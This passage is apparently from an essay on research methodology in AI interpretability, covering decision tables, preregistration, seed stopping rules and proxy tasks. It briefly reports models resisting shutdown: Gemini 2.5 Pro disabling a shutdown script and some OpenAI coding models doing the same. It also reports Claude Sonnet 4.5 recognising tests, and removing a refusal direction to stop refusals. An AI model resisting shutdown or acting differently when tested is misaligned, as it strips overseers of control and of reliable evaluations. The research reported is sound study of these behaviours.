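so the researcher has no reason to prefer continuing to stopping. Now suppose a 2-week test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the project would succeed. The chance that the project would succeed and passes the test is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The chance that it would fail but passes anyway is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If the researcher continues only after a pass, the expected value is

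0.24 × 40 − (0.24 + 0.14) × 12 − 2 = 9.6 − 4.56 − 2 ≈ 3 weeks

The gain comes from avoiding most of the 12-week failures. A pass raises the chance of success to 63%, and a fail lowers it to 10%.

If the test is right only 55% of the time, the same calculation gives

0.165 × 40 − (0.165 + 0.315) × 12 − 2 = 6.6 − 5.76 − 2 ≈ −1.2 weeks

The information from this test is worth about 0.8 weeks, but the test takes 2 weeks to run. To break even, a 2-week test has to be right about 62% of the time. Even a perfect test would be worth only 0.3 × (40 − 12) = 8.4 weeks, so the researcher shouldn't spend longer than that on any test.

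A test is also worth less to someone who is already confident. If the chance of success is 70%, failing the 80% test lowers it to 37%. That is still above the 30% at which continuing breaks even, so the researcher would continue after either result and the test would waste two weeks. Unclear results also reduce a test's value. If half of all runs were unclear regardless of the project's prospects, the original test would be worth 2.5 weeks instead of 5, or half a week after subtracting the two weeks it takes to run.

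All these inputs are guesses, and the value of success is especially hard to estimate. The calculation is most useful for finding out which guesses affect the decision. If the decision is the same whether success is worth 30 weeks or 60, the researcher doesn't need a better estimate of that value.

### Separating predictions from explanations

A decision table is little use if the researcher can quietly rewrite it after seeing the results. Preregistration means posting the research question and analysis plan to a dated public registry beforehand. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, argue that its purpose is to separate prediction from "postdiction", an explanation researchers form after seeing the data. They value both, but point out that data can't test an explanation the same data suggested.

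In hindsight, it is easy to confuse an interpretation formed after seeing the results with a prediction made beforehand, especially if the prediction was vague. Someone who predicts that a treatment will "improve health" might measure five outcomes, find that one improved, and sincerely conclude that it was the relevant one all along.

*Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes how convincing an after-the-fact explanation can be. It compared full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The researchers expected LoRA to keep the model's internal representations closer to the original, and their first analysis supported this. But they had used different settings for polyp images and skin images. With consistent settings, LoRA moved the representations further than full fine-tuning did in every comparison. They could explain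 this result too, because their version of full fine-tuning used smaller updates in the early layers. Both explanations are plausible, so the researchers couldn't have noticed the mistake by asking whether the result made sense.

Researchers who can't predict what their data will look like can preregister a decision tree that specifies, for example, which statistical test to use if the data are badly skewed. A lab that runs several experiments a week can treat each one as exploration, then use the code from any interesting result as the preregistered plan for a second run. This suits toy networks, which researchers can retrain in minutes.

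*What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* describes an informal version of this procedure. Its author trained a network of about 600,000 parameters to add three-digit numbers and used activation patching to find components that seemed to carry out parts of the sum. The list of candidates was then finalized before any were tested on new examples. To pass, a component had to affect the answer in both directions and leave unrelated digits alone, and some that had looked convincing failed.

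Sometimes a written plan forces a researcher to give up a claim. In one project on models that turn text into vectors for search, a researcher suspected that how much fine-tuning changes a model's internal geometry doesn't predict how its performance changes. Testing this on the language model BERT required two kinds of training that changed the geometry by about the same amount. The researcher wrote in advance that the version trained to fill in missing words had to score between 0.28 and 0.36, on a scale where higher scores meant less change. It scored 0.836, which meant its geometry had changed much less than the test required.

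The two versions weren't comparable, so the researcher couldn't make the claim for BERT. This was probably because BERT had originally been trained to fill in missing words, and more of the same training hardly changed it. The researcher admits that, without the written window, they would have been tempted to report that the version with the larger change in geometry also had the larger change in performance. That was true, but it wasn't the claim the experiment was meant to test.

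Another prediction in the same project was correct. Training a model to fill in missing words in Wikipedia articles had made it worse at search, and the cause could have been either the type of training or the choice of text. Before repeating the training on text from the search task itself, the researcher decided that a drop of at least 5 points would mean the type of training was the cause. The drop was 10.2 points. The researcher would probably have drawn the same conclusion without a plan, but couldn't have shown that the threshold came before the result.

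### What preregistration achieves

In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers run the study and agrees to publish the paper whatever they find. Ritchie, in *Doing science backwards*, cites an estimate that 96% of ordinary psychology papers report positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports. Part of the difference may arise because, as Ritchie suggests, the format attracts more careful scientists, who may often use it to recheck doubtful findings.

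Preregistration without that agreement has a weaker record. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered, and did not find fewer positive results or smaller effects in the preregistered group. One possible reason is that a journal can still reject a preregistered study because its results are dull. Neither comparison assigned studies to a format at random, so both provide limited evidence about the formats' effects.

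Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, adds that preregistering a prediction, which shows where a hypothesis came from, is different from preregistering an analysis plan, which shows how the researchers produced their evidence. An interpretability researcher who can't predict which layer of a model stores a behaviour can still decide beforehand how to choose one. This protects against the flexible analysis choices described earlier.

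### When to stop adding seeds

The plan also needs to fix when data collection ends. Suppose a method adds nothing, and a researcher trains five seeds, tests for a difference at the 5% level, and trains five more if the result isn't significant. Each new batch is another chance for luck to push the result over the line, and the researcher stops only when it does. If the spread between runs is known, the chance of a false positive grows like this:

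| Number of times the researcher tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

With no limit on the number of seeds, the researcher would eventually get a significant result. The measured gain would also tend to be too large, because the researcher stopped when it happened to be high.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of seeds in advance. A researcher who wants to check the results along the way can plan five tests and use a 1% threshold for each, which keeps the total chance of a false positive at or below 5% but makes a real effect harder to detect. Stopping early only when the results look hopeless doesn't add false positives, though the researcher can end up discarding a good method after an unlucky start.

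A researcher can also use a likelihood ratio to decide when to stop. If the method adds nothing, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 in its favour is at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher checks it. This holds only if the researcher fixes both hypotheses beforehand and describes the noise correctly.

Exploratory work needs a different kind of limit, because there may be no single test to repeat. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction shows promise, and drops it if they see none. The team recommends talking to someone outside the project at the deadline, and extending it at most once, for a fixed period. The right period depends on how long experiments take, so two weeks would be too short for a project that has to train large models.

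### A plan in stages

Researchers can combine these rules into a plan that puts little work into a method until it has passed a quick test. The table gives a hypothetical plan for a tool meant to reveal a model's hidden rule.

| Stage | Continue if | Stop if | Redesign if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network with a known rule, 20 seeds | The tool finds the rule in at least 17 networks, and a simple baseline finds it in fewer than 10 | The tool finds it in fewer than 10 | The baseline finds it in 10 or more, or the tool finds it in 10 to 16 |
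| Five organisms, each built differently | The tool beats questioning the model on at least four | It does so on two or fewer | It does so on three |
| Behaviour that nobody planted | The whole interval for the gain is above 3 points | The whole interval is below 3 points | The interval includes 3 points, or a positive control fails |

At the toy stage, the researcher checks the baseline first and looks for a harder task if the baseline does well.

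The thresholds for the organisms assume that a tool that adds nothing would still beat questioning on about half of them by luck. Such a tool has a 19% chance of doing so on at least four out of five, compared with 92% for a tool that helps on 90% of organisms. The useless tool would reach the "stop" column 50% of the time and the useful one less than 1% of the time. Three out of five is more likely with the useless tool (31%) than with the useful one (7%), so the researcher should not treat it as a partial success, and should find out what the failures have in common before building more organisms. These figures also assume that the organisms don't share a flaw, so the plan uses different constructions rather than five seeds of one.

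For the last stage, the researcher can follow the CHIVE study, with natural behaviours, measured answers and a baseline that uses only the transcript.

The stages don't have to come in this order. *Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) recommends starting with whatever provides the most information per unit of time. One way to measure this is the average time saved by skipping the other stage if the first one fails. Suppose the toy stage takes 1 week and has a 20% chance of ending the project, while the organisms take 6 weeks and have a 50% chance. Starting with the toy stage saves 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 weeks on average, and starting with the organisms saves 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 weeks. If the toy stage had only a 5% chance of ending the project, starting with it would save 0.3 weeks, and the organisms should come first.

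A researcher should skip the toy stage if almost any method would pass it, or if a good method might fail because it needs the crowded features of a large model. Some behaviours also don't exist in toy networks. For example, researchers couldn't have studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested by using a network that adds numbers.

Sometimes a direct test on the target model is also the quickest. Google DeepMind's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, when working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown did, the model always complied. A toy network would have added nothing here. The explanation may not cover every model, since another group found that some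 of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

The same team is wary of starting open-ended exploration in toy networks, very small language models or model organisms, because researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. It still thinks such projects can be worthwhile if they have a convincing goal and a way to measure progress.

Other researchers do their main work on small models. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which appeared four days after the Google DeepMind essay, defends the aim of understanding networks completely. Its author's team trains small models with sparse connections so that their circuits are easier to read. The circuit for the "Mary" task in GPT-2 Small has more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while the team explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity in its own models with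 about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is imperfect because the team built its models to be readable. But if the aim is to learn what a complete explanation looks like, studying the small models is the main research and can't be skipped.

### Whether a young field can list its hypotheses

Decision tables work only if researchers can anticipate the important results. *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an Anthropic essay by Olah and Jermyn, argues that interpretability is often too young for researchers to do this. Physicists can design an experiment to test general relativity against one rival theory because they have few serious candidates. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics, and comparing the listed explanations would not have revealed it. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether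 it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features at all.

Olah and Jermyn also distrust the single numbers that such tests usually depend on. Their standard example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same averages, standard deviations and correlation that look completely different when plotted. Researchers in a mature field know what the usual measures miss, but those in a young field may measure something very carefully, with many runs and error bars, without knowing whether it tracks the property they care about. This happened at Anthropic when the team changed how it trained its SAEs. The summary statistics looked promising until researchers inspected the features and realised that the statistics were misleading.

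The essay proposes looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern too detailed to be noise or an artefact of the measurement. Chance doesn't produce rows of cells, so Robert Hooke didn't need a significance test when he saw them through a microscope in the seventeenth century, and it wouldn't have mattered if he had looked at hundreds of dull objects first. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability researchers still have many discoveries of this kind to make.

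They accept that researchers can very easily fool themselves this way, and that the structure has to come from the thing being studied. Some methods for highlighting the parts of an image that influence a network produce detailed pictures, but much of that detail comes from the original image.

Random networks are a good test of this argument. Heap and colleagues found that automatic scores often failed to distinguish SAE features in trained models from those in random ones. Sam Marks reported a similar experiment in a comment on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues. His team looked through features from a small Pythia model with random weights. Most had no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to a single word, such as "man". Features from the trained model looked much better. This supports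 Olah and Jermyn, because people saw by inspection a difference that automatic scores can miss. But the team needed the random model as a control to show that the structure came from training, and Marks invited readers to predict the result before reading it.

The statistical reformers accept exploration. Nosek and colleagues call discovery vital and acknowledge that many research programmes begin with few predictions, though they say fewer remain exploratory through a whole series of studies and the writing of a paper. They argue that a paper can simply generate hypotheses, but that it shouldn't then contain p-values, because it hasn't tested anything. Researchers with only one dataset can explore part of it, write down what they expect to find in the rest, and then check.

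Some statisticians also criticize reformers. In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) dispute the claim that exploratory research implies poor statistics, and argue that reformers often present rules that hold only under certain conditions as if they always held. One of their simulations shows the danger that worries Olah and Jermyn. The true slope of a line was 20, but an analysis that ignored measurement error in one variable gave a 95% interval of about 8 to 12. Preregistering that analysis wouldn't fix the error, and other scientists could repeat it and get the same wrong answer.

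Olah and Jermyn therefore have a strong case against requiring a decision table before anyone looks at a new kind of model. Their argument is weaker for claims made after that first look. A researcher who decides after browsing that a feature represents deception has a hypothesis that predicts what should happen to the model's answers when the feature changes. The researcher can then write down which results would count against it.

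### Measured usefulness

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the dialogue that Marks commented on, deals with the related question of how researchers can tell whether a field without settled methods is making progress. Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, who were sceptical of attempts to reverse-engineer networks piece by piece, set a fairly modest standard. They thought a line of research should either become measurably better at some task or have a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful, and they worried about work that met neither condition.

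Nanda replied that a direction can be worth pursuing because it seems promising, as long as experiments provide some feedback. He pointed to induction heads and to a neuron that responds to French text. Models could have been incomprehensible inside, and these findings suggest that they are not. The sceptics agreed that models have more structure than a random network but wanted a much higher standard.

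Greenblatt suggested replacing part of a model with an explanation of it and measuring how much of the model's performance survives, compared with a very simple predictor based on word frequencies. By his rough estimate, an explanation of GPT-4 that preserved less than 98% of its performance would reduce the model to the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation that preserved 90% might therefore cover only abilities that weaker models already had, and leave out whatever made the stronger model dangerous.

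Nanda called this a compelling point but doubted that explanations need to reach 99%. He thought much of the difference between the two models might come from a few crucial places where only the stronger one is right. He also thought that replacing components disturbs a model in ways that make a good explanation look worse. One of the best explanations at the time, for a copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small, accounted for 77% of the head's effect, or 30% to 40% in a stricter version.

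The participants did not settle this, but they identified an experiment that could. They would choose a task that small models can't do, such as hard multiple-choice questions, and look for a circuit that preserves 80% of a large model's advantage over a small one. The sceptics expected Nanda to fail but encouraged him to try, because the result would directly test one of his reasons for optimism. They also insisted that finding a circuit wouldn't be enough, since researchers would still have to show that they had correctly described what its parts do.

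The sceptics proposed a similar test for refusals. If researchers understood why a model refuses requests, they should be able to write an innocent-looking request that it would refuse. Researchers later found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations, and correctly predicted that removing this direction would stop a model from refusing. That was a real prediction, but it was about a change to the model's internals, not the kind of prompt the sceptics had asked for.

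### Proxy tasks

By December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind had moved closer to the sceptics, partly because of the disappointing SAE results. They now recommend that every project have a proxy task, an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards a goal involving future ones. If the goal is to find hidden aims in powerful systems, the proxy might be to find an aim that other researchers have trained into a model. To judge a proxy, they ask whether success on it would make them believe they were closer to the goal, and they look for another if it wouldn't.

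A proxy task can come after exploration. In one project the team supervised, researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with the model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to reconsider. The original model could also backtrack fairly well when given the word. The researchers concluded that it already had the ability but didn't use it at the right points. To test this, they generated the answers with the original model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Although they devised the test after exploring, it could still have failed.

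Jack Lindsey, who leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic, puts less weight on such tasks, which he finds useful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the work. Researchers on his team began one project with the question "What is the Assistant?" and worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations associated with the model's usual persona. Google DeepMind's team considers this approach unusually successful, but notes that Lindsey's group has very good judgement about what to pursue and early access to new models, where there is nearly always something to discover. Researchers without those advantages may need stricter limits.

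A commenter on Google DeepMind's essay objected more broadly that the most important breakthroughs come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have asked Newton or Darwin to explain in advance how their theories would be used. The team accepts that this may be true and thinks part of the field should work this way. But it expects curiosity-driven research to be over-represented already, because researchers enjoy it, and says researchers can use the two-week limit to decide whether to continue. Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for the objection, because people forget the many scientists whose curiosity led nowhere.

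Proxy tasks can also go wrong when researchers optimise for them. A lie detector might score perfectly by detecting when a model writes "I should lie now", but miss every lie that the model plans more carefully. The team recommends regularly looking for ways a proxy could differ from the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a largely favourable review of the essay, objects that this advice doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the goal.

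In the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Lindsey's team wanted to suppress the model's recognition of tests and then measure how often it misbehaved. If they had chosen the intervention that produced the most misbehaviour, the final measurement would have reflected that choice, so they could safely optimise only how well the intervention suppressed recognition. Researchers with a proxy task can partly guard against the same problem by setting aside a second measurement that they never optimise, and deciding in advance to replace the proxy if its scores keep rising while the second measurement stays flat.
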